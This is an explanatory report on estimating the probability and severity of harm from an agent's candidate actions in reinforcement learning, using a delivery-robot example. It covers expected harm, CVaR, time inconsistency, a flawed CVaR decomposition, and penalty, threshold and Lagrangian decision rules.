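# Estimating the Probability and Severity of Harm from Candidate Actions in Reinforcement Learning

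## What it means to estimate the risk of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act on its surroundings, called the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Estimating the risk of an action means judging, before the agent takes it, how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Engineers make the same kind of estimate for power plants and spacecraft. A learning agent needs one at every step for every candidate action (each action available in its current state), often while it is still learning how its environment behaves.

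### Reward, return and action value

A delivery robot might be at the edge of a busy yard, with a parcel for the building on the far side. Its state includes its position, its battery charge and what its sensors detect of the traffic. Its candidate actions are to cut across the yard, go round the outside, or wait. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The policy also determines what the robot does after that choice, such as whether it brakes if a forklift appears when it is halfway across.

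One action can bring rewards for a long time afterwards, so the agent needs a total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this total the return and writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts as 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps counts as 0.84, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. The same arithmetic applies to losses. A loss of 200 that falls 100 steps from now enters the sum at about 73, so a designer who discounts in order to speed the robot up also makes late accidents look cheap.

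The return from a single run depends partly on chance, so *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes the return, which the agent actually collects, from value, which is the average return. (In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) use "return" for the average itself.) The action value, q(s, a), is the average discounted return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows its policy. A conventional agent estimates this value for each candidate action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

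### Three candidates and their harms

Suppose the robot's designers put these figures on its options, in the same units as its reward:

| Candidate action | Earns | Failure probability | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 12 | 2% | 200 | 4 |
| Go round | 8 | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Wait | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A harm event is an outcome that the designers have defined in advance as bad. It might be a collision for cutting across, or a scuffed parcel for going round. The failure probability is the chance that the harm event occurs within a stated horizon after the action, given how the agent acts afterwards. The horizon here is one delivery, and a robot with worse brakes or a more reckless policy would have a failure probability above 2% for the same first move. Severity is the size of the loss if the harm event occurs. Expected harm is failure probability multiplied by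 severity, summed over the possible harm events. This gives 0.02 × 200 = 4 for cutting across and 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 for going round.

Going round is fifteen times as likely to cause harm as cutting across, but the worst harm it can cause is one fortieth as severe. Which action is riskier therefore depends on whether risk means probability, severity or some combination of the two.

An agent that maximises average return subtracts the expected harm from what each action earns. This gives 8 for cutting across, 6.5 for going round and 1 for waiting, so the agent cuts across. In 100 crossings, it should expect 98 clean runs that earn 1,176 in total and two collisions that lose a net 376, which leaves 800, or 8 per crossing. The calculation is correct, but gains from the clean runs offset losses from the collisions, and the average doesn't show how unevenly the outcomes are spread. García and Fernández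 reproduce a starker example that Matthias Heger published in 1994. Two policies have average returns of 311 and 310 (plus an identical small term for later rewards), but their worst possible returns are 44 and 310 respectively. Maximising the average selects the policy that can fall to 44, because its average is one unit higher.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the loss is. A courier firm with a thousand robots can treat a collision as a repair bill and judge actions by their average loss. If the 200 stands for an injured person, or for a loss that would bankrupt the firm, there may be no later runs to offset it.

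Reporting expected harm separately helps, but it still combines probability and severity into one number. An action with an 80% chance of losing 5 has an expected harm of 4, the same as cutting across. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to "probability times consequence" because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred "probability and consequence". On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers form a list of triplets of scenario, probability and damage, from which an analyst can plot the chance of a loss at least as large as any given size. For the robot, the two plots cross, because going round has the higher chance of losing at least any given amount up to 5, while cutting across has the higher chance of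 losing at least any larger amount.

Later writers mostly agree. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, defines risk as the product of probability and damage, typically in euros per year, then offers the triplets as the more general definition. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected loss a simple but insufficient definition because it may inform someone who cares about average losses but cannot support a risk-averse decision maker, who gives more weight to the extremes. Expected harm seems adequate as long as the probability and severity are recorded with it.

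The table's common unit and its zero for waiting are both questionable. Somebody had to decide that a collision is worth 200 when a delivery is worth 12, and the robot cannot learn by trial and error whether that was right. Engineers often convert damage into money. Kaplan and Garrick also allow damage to be measured in several dimensions, such as lives and property, though this makes options harder to compare. The zero for waiting holds only because the list of harm events includes nothing a stationary robot could cause, such as blocking a fire exit. To account for such omissions, Kaplan and Garrick add a category for scenarios nobody has thought of and give it its own probability. That probability is hard to estimate, but leaving the category out amounts to setting it to zero.

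### Measuring the worst cases

Some risk measures fall between the average and the single worst outcome because they look at a chosen share of bad cases. Two are in common use, and value at risk is the older and simpler one. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, defines it as the largest outcome that an action attains with at least a stated probability. At 95%, the value at risk of cutting across is 12, because 98 crossings in 100 bring in the full 12. It would still be 12 if the collision's severity rose from 200 to 2,000, because value at risk limits how often bad outcomes occur but doesn't measure their severity.

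Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap by averaging the outcomes over a stated worst fraction of cases. For cutting across, the worst 5% means the five worst crossings in a hundred. Two end in a collision, with a net outcome of 12 − 200 = −188, and three bring in 12, so the average is −68. If the severity were 2,000 instead of 200, the average would be −788. CVaR depends heavily on the chosen fraction. Over the worst 2%, the CVaR of cutting across is −188, and over all cases it is the ordinary average, 8.

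Papers differ in whether they apply CVaR to returns or to costs. *R2L* (2025) averages the lowest returns, whereas *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the highest costs. Both average the worst outcomes, but a higher CVaR is better when computed on returns and worse when computed on costs.

### Chance, ignorance and calibration

The 2% could equally describe chance in the yard or the limits of what the robot knows. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the next throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance in the environment. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are also in doubt. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More throws reduce the doubt about the loading, but they don't make the next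 throw of a fair die more predictable.

The robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. Forklifts may come round a blind corner at random, and more experience will not change that. If the robot has crossed the yard only a few dozen times, the 2% is also a rough guess, and the true rate could be several times higher. A pothole is a purely epistemic danger because once the robot has mapped it, it can steer round it every time.

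Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence given what someone knows. They define a scale for probability using a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. Someone equally confident that a one-time event will happen gives it the same probability. Because probability depends on what someone knows, the risk of an action is relative to an observer. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, two robots with different sensors can assign different failure probabilities to the same crossing without either reasoning incorrectly.

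*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses "risk" only for the inherent uncertainty of the environment, while *R2L* also uses it for uncertainty that comes from the agent's ignorance. The wider usage looks better for an agent about to act, because a collision carries the same penalty of 200 whichever kind of uncertainty was behind it.

If a stated probability expresses confidence, the usual way to check it is to measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The robot is well calibrated if harm follows on about 2% of the occasions when it estimates a 2% probability of harm, and the same holds for its other estimates.

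Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Suppose one crossing in five takes place on wet ground, where the chance of a collision is 10%, and the rest on dry ground, where it is zero. An estimate of 2% for every crossing is then perfectly calibrated, because 2% of all crossings end in a collision, but it is useless for telling wet crossings from dry ones. Simeone makes the general point that a predictor is calibrated even if it ignores its observations and always gives the overall base rate. He also proves that an agent with only a calibrated predictor to go on can do no better, on average across situations, than to act on its predictions. The robot that always estimates 2% keeps cutting across in the wet, where the true average outcome is 12 − 20 = −8. A robot that estimates 10% in the wet and 0% in the dry is equally well calibrated and would go round when the ground is wet. Calibration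 of the failure probability also doesn't test the severity estimate, so the 200 could be wrong even when the 2% is perfectly calibrated.

### What the field has called risk

García and Fernández, surveying reinforcement learning research up to 2015, found several meanings of "risk" in use. Researchers did not always mean probability and severity. Some defined risk as the variance of the return, its spread around the average. Variance penalises a return above the average as heavily as one equally far below it, and it can understate rare but very severe events. Others sought the policy whose worst possible return was highest, however improbable that return might be. When Chris Gaskett tried a learning algorithm of this type on a simulated walk along a cliff, he found it so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki defined risk as the probability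 of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy. This is close to failure probability as defined above, but it leaves out severity, and the agent has to reach error states repeatedly to learn this probability.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines risk by the likelihood and magnitude of negative effects, as this report does, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the meaning of "risk" still depends on the measure an author picks.

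Many of the risks studied in reinforcement learning research could not harm anyone. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022 and listed 178 risk factors, meaning dangerous or undesirable features of the agent's environment. It rated each by the worst result it could lead to. The most common rating, given to 67 factors, was no real-world severity, because the experiment was abstract, such as a grid of squares with holes in it. It rated another 74 low or medium, and only 37, about one in five, high or fatal, mostly in applications such as self-driving cars, robotics and patient treatment.

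Of the 178 factors, 111 correspond to some real-life threat, so the field does not ignore real harm. But the ratings describe what a failure would mean if someone put the system to use, so a factor rated "fatal" may well be a crash in a driving simulator. The ratings also depend on the reviewers' own reading of each experiment.

When Villalobos-Arias and colleagues sorted factors by frequency, they classed 112 as guaranteed, meaning that the bad result is certain once the agent takes the wrong action in the wrong place, such as stepping into a hole. Four factors had a frequency of 1% to 10%, the range that would include the robot's collision. None were classed below 1%, although the reviewers could not assign a frequency to 35. At least up to 2022, researchers had mostly studied dangers that an agent can learn to avoid by meeting them a few times. They had studied almost no dangers that are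 both improbable and severe, for which estimates are hardest to obtain and errors do the most harm.

According to Paté-Cornell, risk analysts base figures like 2% and 200 on operating records, data from similar systems elsewhere, tests, models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, used experience with submarine reactors. For learning agents, the evidence comes from mathematical theory, simulated trials, controlled experiments in simulators and on robots, hospital patients' records, studies of expert judgement, tests on agents built from language models, and systems already in use in aircraft and software development.

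## How risk builds up over a sequence of actions

The designers' 2% figure for cutting across the yard covers a whole delivery, but the robot has to assign it to a single first move. Most of the danger comes later, from forklifts the robot has not met yet and from how it responds to them. Scoring a candidate action therefore requires propagating risk from later steps back to the current one. This is easy for failure probability but hard for CVaR, where a faulty method went eight years without a published counterexample.

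### A recursion for failure probability

Suppose that rolling off the kerb carries a 1% chance of an immediate collision. There is also a 10% chance that the move puts the robot in front of a forklift. Its policy there is to brake, which leaves a 10% chance of a collision before the delivery ends. In the other 89% of cases the way is clear and nothing more can go wrong. The failure probability of the first move is then

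0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.02.

The general rule has the same form. The failure probability of an action is the chance of harm at the next state, plus the chance of surviving that state times the risk from there on. In symbols,

F(s, a) = P(harm at the next state) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × F(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the harmless next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and a′ is the action the policy picks in s′. F is zero wherever the task has ended safely.

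The recursion uses Peter Geibel's 2001 definition of risk as the probability of ending in an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show that this probability is a kind of return. The agent receives a second, undiscounted signal, which is 1 if the run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. The signal's total over a run is therefore 1 or 0, and the average total is the failure probability. Any algorithm that learns average returns from experience can learn this probability without a model of the environment. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the observed signal plus its estimate for the next action. Later researchers trained neural networks on the same recursion.

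Geibel and Wysotzki argue against the simpler approach of subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the robot crashes, because the designer then never learns the probability of a crash and so cannot keep it below a chosen limit. They also think it inappropriate for a return that measures a chemical plant's yield to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people.

In their definition, an error state ends the run. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) keeps this feature and counts states as errors if they involve damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside them. Ending the run at the first error suits collisions, but it suits scuffed parcels less well, because a robot can scuff several in one trip and the probability of at least one scuff doesn't distinguish one from five.

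### Later behaviour and the horizon

The 10% risk in front of the forklift assumed that the robot would brake. If the robot instead tries to cross before the forklift, and collides 40% of the time, the same first move has a failure probability of 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 5%. If it reverses at once and collides 2% of the time, that probability is 1.2%.

The choice of risk estimate depends on which policy will control the robot after the action. The estimate for the current policy describes what will happen if the robot keeps behaving as it does now, but it goes out of date as the robot learns. The estimate for the safest policy is the lowest risk any later behaviour could achieve. It seems right when a cautious controller will take over after the action, and too low otherwise. If the agent will go on to pursue reward, the estimate should be for a reward-seeking policy.

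Geibel and Wysotzki compared the safest and the most rewarding behaviour on a grid of 36 cells. Eleven cells along two edges were error states, two others were goals, and 21% of moves went in an unintended direction. Under the safest policy, the risk was below 13% from all 25 cells that were not error states. Under the policy with the highest average return, the risk from two of those cells was above 13%, while the average value across starting cells rose only from 0.442 to 0.46. They also found that heading for the error states as fast as possible produced no more variance in the return than heading for the goals as fast as possible, so an agent that measured risk by variance would not have detected the difference.

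The horizon matters at least as much as the policy. If a task has a 10% risk of failure at each of 25 steps, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so the overall failure probability is about 93%. The robot's 2% risk per crossing grows in the same way, to 64% over 50 crossings. Keeping the total risk for all 50 to 2% would require a risk of about 0.04% per crossing. This is a reason to set a risk budget for the whole task.

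The multiplication is valid only if each 10% is the risk at that step given that the agent has survived so far. Uncertainty about a lasting fact doesn't accumulate in the same way as a new risk at each step. Suppose the 10% is instead the chance that the robot left the factory with faulty brakes, which would fail at first use. Then the risk over 25 steps is still 10%, because a robot that survives the first step has working brakes.

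The estimated probability of harm can become useless if it has no horizon. If every step carries at least some fixed risk, however small, harm is eventually certain and every candidate action scores 100%. A very short horizon can miss harm that comes later. For example, a robot that turns into a dead-end alley with a lorry behind it may be safe for the next three steps, even though it has no way out.

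Many algorithms avoid choosing a horizon by discounting the risk, as they do the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of failing now. The discounted figure is the chance that harm occurs before a random stopping time, if the run has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, rather than the chance that harm occurs at all. Geibel and Wysotzki show that it never exceeds the true risk, so reading it as the probability of harm can understate the danger.

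They discounted the risk because their algorithm may oscillate between policies instead of settling when the reward is discounted and the risk is not. They suggested learning with the discounted risk and keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to check whether the policy is safe enough. On the grid, this produced the same policy as learning with the true risk. Keeping both estimates looks like a useful safeguard that takes little extra work.

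### Learning the spread of outcomes

Failure probability does not account for severity. Expected harm does, and it is easy to add because it uses the same recursion but counts a failure as its severity, such as 200, instead of as 1. The recursion works because an average of averages is still an average. CVaR lacks this property, and the agent must know the distribution of its returns to compute it.

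Distributional reinforcement learning estimates that spread. For each state and action the agent stores a set of quantiles, which are the values that given fractions of returns fall below. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, use quantile regression for this, a technique they credit to Dabney and colleagues (2018). The agent adjusts each quantile to reduce the loss

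|τ − 1[u < 0]| × |u|

where τ is the quantile's fraction, u is a sampled return minus the current estimate, and 1[u < 0] equals 1 when the sample falls below the estimate and 0 otherwise. For the 5% quantile, a sample below the estimate pulls it down with a force of 0.95 and a sample above pushes it up with a force of 0.05. The forces balance when 5% of the samples lie below. (In practice the loss is quadratic for small errors, which makes learning steadier.) The agent doesn't have to wait for a run to finish to get its samples. It adds the reward it has just received to the discounted quantiles it already holds for the next state and action.

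An agent can estimate CVaR by averaging the quantiles that cover the worst cases. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles for cutting across, the lowest two are −188 and the rest are 12, so the worst 5% average −68, which is correct. With 20 quantiles, the lowest one is at the 2.5% mark, but collisions make up only the worst 2% of outcomes. All 20 quantiles therefore equal 12, and the estimate misses the collisions even if the agent has learned every quantile perfectly.

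The CVaR can also be calculated from a separate estimate instead of the quantiles. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mobile robot with quantile regression for its ordinary costs, but estimated the costs of safety violations separately. They smoothed the violation costs from past experience into a continuous distribution, took its CVaR and added a penalty for it to the training loss. This keeps harm as a separate quantity, but the estimate of the tail still depends on how many violations the robot has recorded.

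### The worst runs or the worst steps

When there are several steps, "the worst half of cases" can mean two things. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes them with a two-step example. In an equivalent version, the agent flips a fair coin at each of two steps and receives a penalty of 2 or 0 each time, so the total is 4, 2, 2 or 0 with equal probability.

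Static CVaR looks at the total. The worst half of runs cost 4 and 2, so it is 3. Dynamic CVaR takes the worst half at every step, working backwards. At the second flip the worst half costs 2, whatever happened before. At the first flip the worst half costs 2, plus the 2 just computed for the second, which makes 4. With a risk measure ρ, rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ, Moghimi and Ku write the nested calculation as

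ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))).

A total cost of 4 happens in only a quarter of runs, so dynamic CVaR is stricter than an average over the worst half of runs, and it gets stricter as steps are added. With ten flips, static CVaR is about 12.5. Dynamic CVaR is 20, a total that requires ten bad flips in a row and occurs once in 1,024 runs. A designer who asks for caution about the worst half probably doesn't want this much caution. Rigter notes that dynamic risk can be much more conservative than static risk and is harder to interpret.

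A popular shortcut is for the agent to learn the distribution of returns for each action and, in every state, pick the action whose worst 10% of returns, say, has the highest average. Moghimi and Ku point out that this need not optimise either static or dynamic CVaR. The worst 10% of outcomes from a state halfway through a run may have little to do with the worst 10% of whole runs.

### Time inconsistency

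Dynamic CVaR remains attractive because static CVaR is time-inconsistent. A plan that is best at the start can look wrong to the same agent later, even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

An example from Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, shows this. The numbers are now rewards, so higher is better. A fair coin sends the agent to state A or state B. State B pays 200 whatever the agent does. In state A it has three candidate actions, and it cares about the average of the worst half of outcomes. (For the bold gamble, the payoffs below are ones that reproduce the published results.)

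| Action in A | Pays | Worst half, judged before the coin | Worst half, judged in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate gamble | −100 or 400, at even odds | 50 | −100 |
| Bold gamble | −600 (1 in 4) or 600 (3 in 4) | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin is flipped, the moderate gamble is the best choice. If the agent plays safe in A, every visit to A pays 0, and those visits make up the worst half of runs. If it takes the moderate gamble, half the visits to A pay 400 and leave the worst half. Runs through B that pay 200 replace them, so the average of the worst half rises to (−100 + 200) / 2 = 50. Once the agent is in A, however, it can no longer reach B. The worst half of the moderate gamble's outcomes are then all losses of 100, so the gamble looks like the worst of the three options.

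An agent that wants the best static CVaR must therefore stick to a plan it would reject if it started afresh in A. Its attitude to risk has to depend on what has already happened. Moghimi and Ku report that the agent typically becomes more cautious after good luck, because a loss could still put the run in the worst half. After bad luck, the run is probably there already, and a gamble may lift it out.

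### A decomposition that overstates safety

Because the agent's attitude to risk has to change along the way, some algorithms add the current risk level (the worst fraction of outcomes considered) to the state and update it at each step. Yinlam Chow and colleagues published one in 2015, and many others built on it.

It rests on another way to compute CVaR. Suppose an opponent can change the probabilities of the agent's runs to make the average as low as possible, but can at most double any of them. He does best by doubling the worst half and deleting the rest, and the resulting average is the CVaR of the worst half. (For the worst 5%, he could multiply by up to 20.) He can also make these changes in stages, first to the coin and then to the outcomes inside state A. If he raises the chance of A from 50% to 100%, he has already doubled every run through A, so A counts at its plain average.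 If he leaves the coin fair, he can still double the worst half of outcomes within A. In this example, the probability y that he gives A is also the risk level that the agent then faces there.

For a policy that acts the same way at every risk level, the staged calculation gives the correct CVaR. Chow and colleagues went further and let the agent choose the best action separately for each level. Here is what happens in the example:

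- If y is below 50%, the safe action is best in A. The overall value is y × 0 + (1 − y) × 200, which is more than 100.
- If y is above 50%, the bold gamble is best, and the overall value is 400y − 100, again more than 100.
- The opponent does best at exactly 50%, where the value is 100.

The algorithm therefore reports a CVaR of 100. When the agent runs the resulting policy, it arrives in A at the 50% level and plays safe, which ties with the bold gamble. It collects 0 in half of all runs, so its true CVaR is 0. The moderate gamble would have given 50, but the algorithm doesn't select it at any level.

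The calculation is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing the opponent's choice of y, while a real agent has one course of action for the situation it is in. If that action is to play safe in A, the opponent would raise the chance of A to 100% and lower the average to 0. This outcome was excluded from the calculation because the agent was assumed to switch at 100% to the bold gamble, whose plain average is 300.

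Hau and colleagues show that tracking the risk level more finely doesn't help, that raising the stakes on the bold gamble can make the error arbitrarily large, and that such failures can arise for any worst fraction strictly between 0 and 100%. Their result contradicts optimality claims in several papers and affects applications to motion planning for automated vehicles. It also affects a 2021 algorithm for agents with uncertain models, which forms a chapter of Rigter's thesis. Overstating safety is about the worst kind of error for this purpose, since people use CVaR when they most want to avoid a bad surprise.

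### The 2025 diagnosis

The counterexample proved that the method could fail, but not when. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the condition. The reported CVaR is correct exactly when some set of risk levels, one for each state along a run, meets three requirements. The levels must multiply to the opponent's true reweighting of whole runs, balance at each step, and be levels at which the policy really takes the actions it took.

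No such set exists in the example. The true worst half consists of all the visits to A, so the level at A would have to be 100%, but the policy takes the safe action only at levels of 50% or below.

They also prove that the reported value is never lower than the true CVaR. The error does so much damage in a search because an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest reported value will favour policies whose values are inflated. One available policy takes the moderate gamble at levels of 50% and above and plays safe below that. Its true value is 50, the best possible, and its reported value is also 50, but the search passes it over for a policy whose value is wrongly reported as 100.

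Godbout and Durand use the same example to show that the method cannot, in general, train one policy to serve every appetite for risk, which was another hope for it. The best action in A is to play safe for an agent concerned with the worst 25% of runs, the moderate gamble for the worst 50% and the bold gamble for the worst 75%. All three agents reach A with the same risk level, 50%, so a single policy cannot choose the best action for each of them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

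### Remedies and their assumptions

The best-established fix adds past gains and losses to the state instead of the risk level. It uses a third formula for CVaR, which divides the average shortfall below a target z by the worst fraction and subtracts the result from z. The CVaR is the highest value this can reach over all targets. For a fixed target, the shortfall is an ordinary average, so the ordinary recursion works if the agent knows how much it has collected so far.

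With a target of 200 in the example, the average shortfall in A is 200 for playing safe, 150 for the moderate gamble and 200 for the bold one, so the agent picks the moderate gamble. It visits A in half of runs, so its average shortfall over all runs is 75. The formula then gives the correct answer, 200 − 75 / 0.5 = 50.

Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not apply to methods of this kind. These methods are harder to compute because the running total they track can take any value, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1 and is easier to divide into a table. Godbout and Durand still see practical appeal in risk levels for that reason, and they leave open whether an exact method exists for a single chosen level.

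The alternatives have drawbacks. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition is correct for value at risk, but value at risk ignores how bad the worst cases are. Dynamic CVaR is time-consistent and needs no record of the past, but it makes the agent more cautious. For an agent that has to account for severe harm over a long task, the running total seems the best of these options when the computation is feasible.

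All of these results depend on substantial assumptions. Godbout and Durand assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed horizon and deterministic policies, and the calculations treat every transition probability as known. The counterexample still holds, because a method that fails on a two-state problem with known probabilities is not correct in general, but the assumptions limit the positive results. Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy for its weighted mix of reward and risk only in restricted cases, such as a finite set of states with the same discount for both reward and risk. They say the guarantee is lost once a neural network replaces the table.

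The recursion for failure probability also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Geibel and Wysotzki encountered this problem when they applied their method to a simulated chemical tank with random inflows. A controller whose only input is the current time cannot detect that the tank is about to overflow. If its input also included its recent actions, it could detect this after keeping the outlet shut for several steps, and it would give a different failure probability to the same action at the same time.

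## Rules for choosing an action from risk scores

Even with a correct risk score for every candidate action, an agent needs a rule for weighing harm against reward. Four kinds of rule are common in reinforcement learning, and what the delivery robot should do depends on which one it uses. It can cut across the yard (reward 12, with a 2% chance of losing 200), go round (reward 8, with a 30% chance of losing 5) or wait (reward 1, with no risk).

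### A price on harm

The simplest rule subtracts a penalty from the reward:

score(a) = R(a) − w × H(a)

where R(a) is what action a earns, H(a) is its expected harm and w is a weight that the designer sets. Cutting across scores 12 − 4w, going round scores 8 − 1.5w and waiting scores 1. With a weight of 1 this is the ordinary average return, and the robot cuts across, by 8 to 6.5. Above a weight of 1.6 it goes round, and above about 4.7 it waits.

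When a rule scores each action by its reward minus its weighted risk, the weight sets how much extra reward makes up for each unit of risk, and it stays the same however large the harm is. A large enough reward therefore justifies any risk, which seems wrong for injuries.

The choice of action also depends on what the weight multiplies. García and Fernández describe versions of this formula that replace H with the variance of the return or the probability of an error state. If the robot's designers penalise only the probability of failure, cutting across scores higher than going round at every weight, because it earns more and fails less often. The robot cuts across until the weight passes 550, and then it waits.

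### A limit on probability

A threshold filter forbids every action whose failure probability exceeds a limit. The agent then takes the highest-earning action that remains:

maximise R(a) subject to P(harm | a) ≤ limit

If the probability of any harm is limited to 5%, the robot can't go round, so it cuts across. Limiting the probability of a loss above 100 to 1% instead rules out cutting across, so the robot goes round.

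A risk limit rules out every action above it, whatever the reward, and ignores harm when choosing among the rest. The robot would still cut across under the 5% limit if the penalty for a collision were 20,000, and it would still go round under the 1% limit if the reward for a crossing were 1,200. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as the first drawback of constrained methods, because a poor one is either too permissive or too restrictive.

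### The worst cases

Another option is to choose the action with the highest CVaR:

maximise CVaR_α(G | a)

where G is the return and α is the worst fraction of cases that counts. Over the worst 5%, cutting across scores −68, going round 3 and waiting 1, so the robot goes round.

For an action with one possible loss, CVaR equals R − H/α as long as α is at least the failure probability. At α = 0.05, cutting across has a CVaR of 12 − 4/0.05 = −68, the same as its score with a penalty weight of 20. With that weight, going round would score 8 − 30 = −22, but its CVaR is 3 because the robot can't lose more than 5 on one trip. A heavy penalty therefore makes the robot wait, but under CVaR it never waits in this example, whatever the value of α. It cuts across under CVaR only when α exceeds 62.5%.

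*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) uses a rule related to value at risk. The agent picks the action with the best outcome it can guarantee at a set probability. At 95% the robot would cut across, which guarantees 12, and at 99% it would go round, which guarantees 3. The guarantee must hold for each action separately, because a guarantee averaged over all decisions could hide frequent failures of an action the agent rarely picks.

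### A budget for average harm

A designer can also limit the average harm of the whole policy:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average reward under policy π, J_C is its average harm and d is the budget. Suppose the budget is 2 per delivery. Always cutting across causes an average harm of 4, and always going round causes 1.5. The best policy cuts across on 20% of deliveries and goes round on the other 80%. This uses the whole budget and earns 8.8 per delivery, against 8 for always going round.

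Most algorithms look for such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which takes the place of the weight. The agent maximises R − λ(H − d), and after each batch of deliveries it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average harm − d))

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when it is under.

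Suppose the robot starts with λ at 0 and a step size of 0.25. It cuts across for four batches, and λ rises by 0.5 each time, reaching 2. It then goes round for four batches while λ falls to 1.5, cuts across for one batch, and repeats this five-batch cycle. From then on it cuts across in one batch out of five, which is the correct 20%. But λ never settles, and no single batch follows the best policy.

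Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds more generally. If the agent keeps updating the multipliers and follows the best policy for each new set, it meets its constraints in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. If it stops updating at an arbitrary moment, it may end up with a bad policy. Their algorithm therefore keeps updating the multipliers after training. The guarantee covers long-run averages, so it permits the robot's four expensive batches at the start.

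Real agents also need time to learn a new policy when the multiplier changes. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulations, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier passed the switching point. Delays like this make the multiplier overshoot. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports results that varied widely with the step size, and a multiplier that kept growing without converging.

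Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed damping the swings with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the violation is changing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the controller adds settings to tune and often does no better in practice.

### When a penalty and a constraint agree

A fixed penalty selects the same policy as a constraint if its weight equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier and only one policy is best at that weight. With a budget of 1.5, the robot should always go round, and any weight between 1.6 and 4.7 achieves this. With a budget of 2, the multiplier is 1.6. At that weight, cutting across and going round both score 5.6 after the penalty, so every mix of the two scores the same, including the 20:80 mix that the constraint selects.

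*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two formulations reach the same best value. In the robot's case, the tied score of 5.6 plus the value of the budget, 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, gives 8.8, the reward of the best mixed policy. The two formulations can still lead to different policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between its two available moves at every step. No fixed set of weights singles out that policy, because under any weights either the agent neglects a region or all policies tie.

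The gap is wider if the agent cannot randomise. Suppose the robot could also cross at half speed, which earns 9 with an expected harm of 2.5. Under a harm limit of 2.5, this is the best single action. But it never scores highest under a weighted penalty, because cutting across scores higher at any weight below 2 and going round scores higher at any weight above 1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the same problem arises in training neural networks. They prove that, with the right weight, a fixed penalty matches a constraint in convex problems, but deep learning problems are rarely convex.

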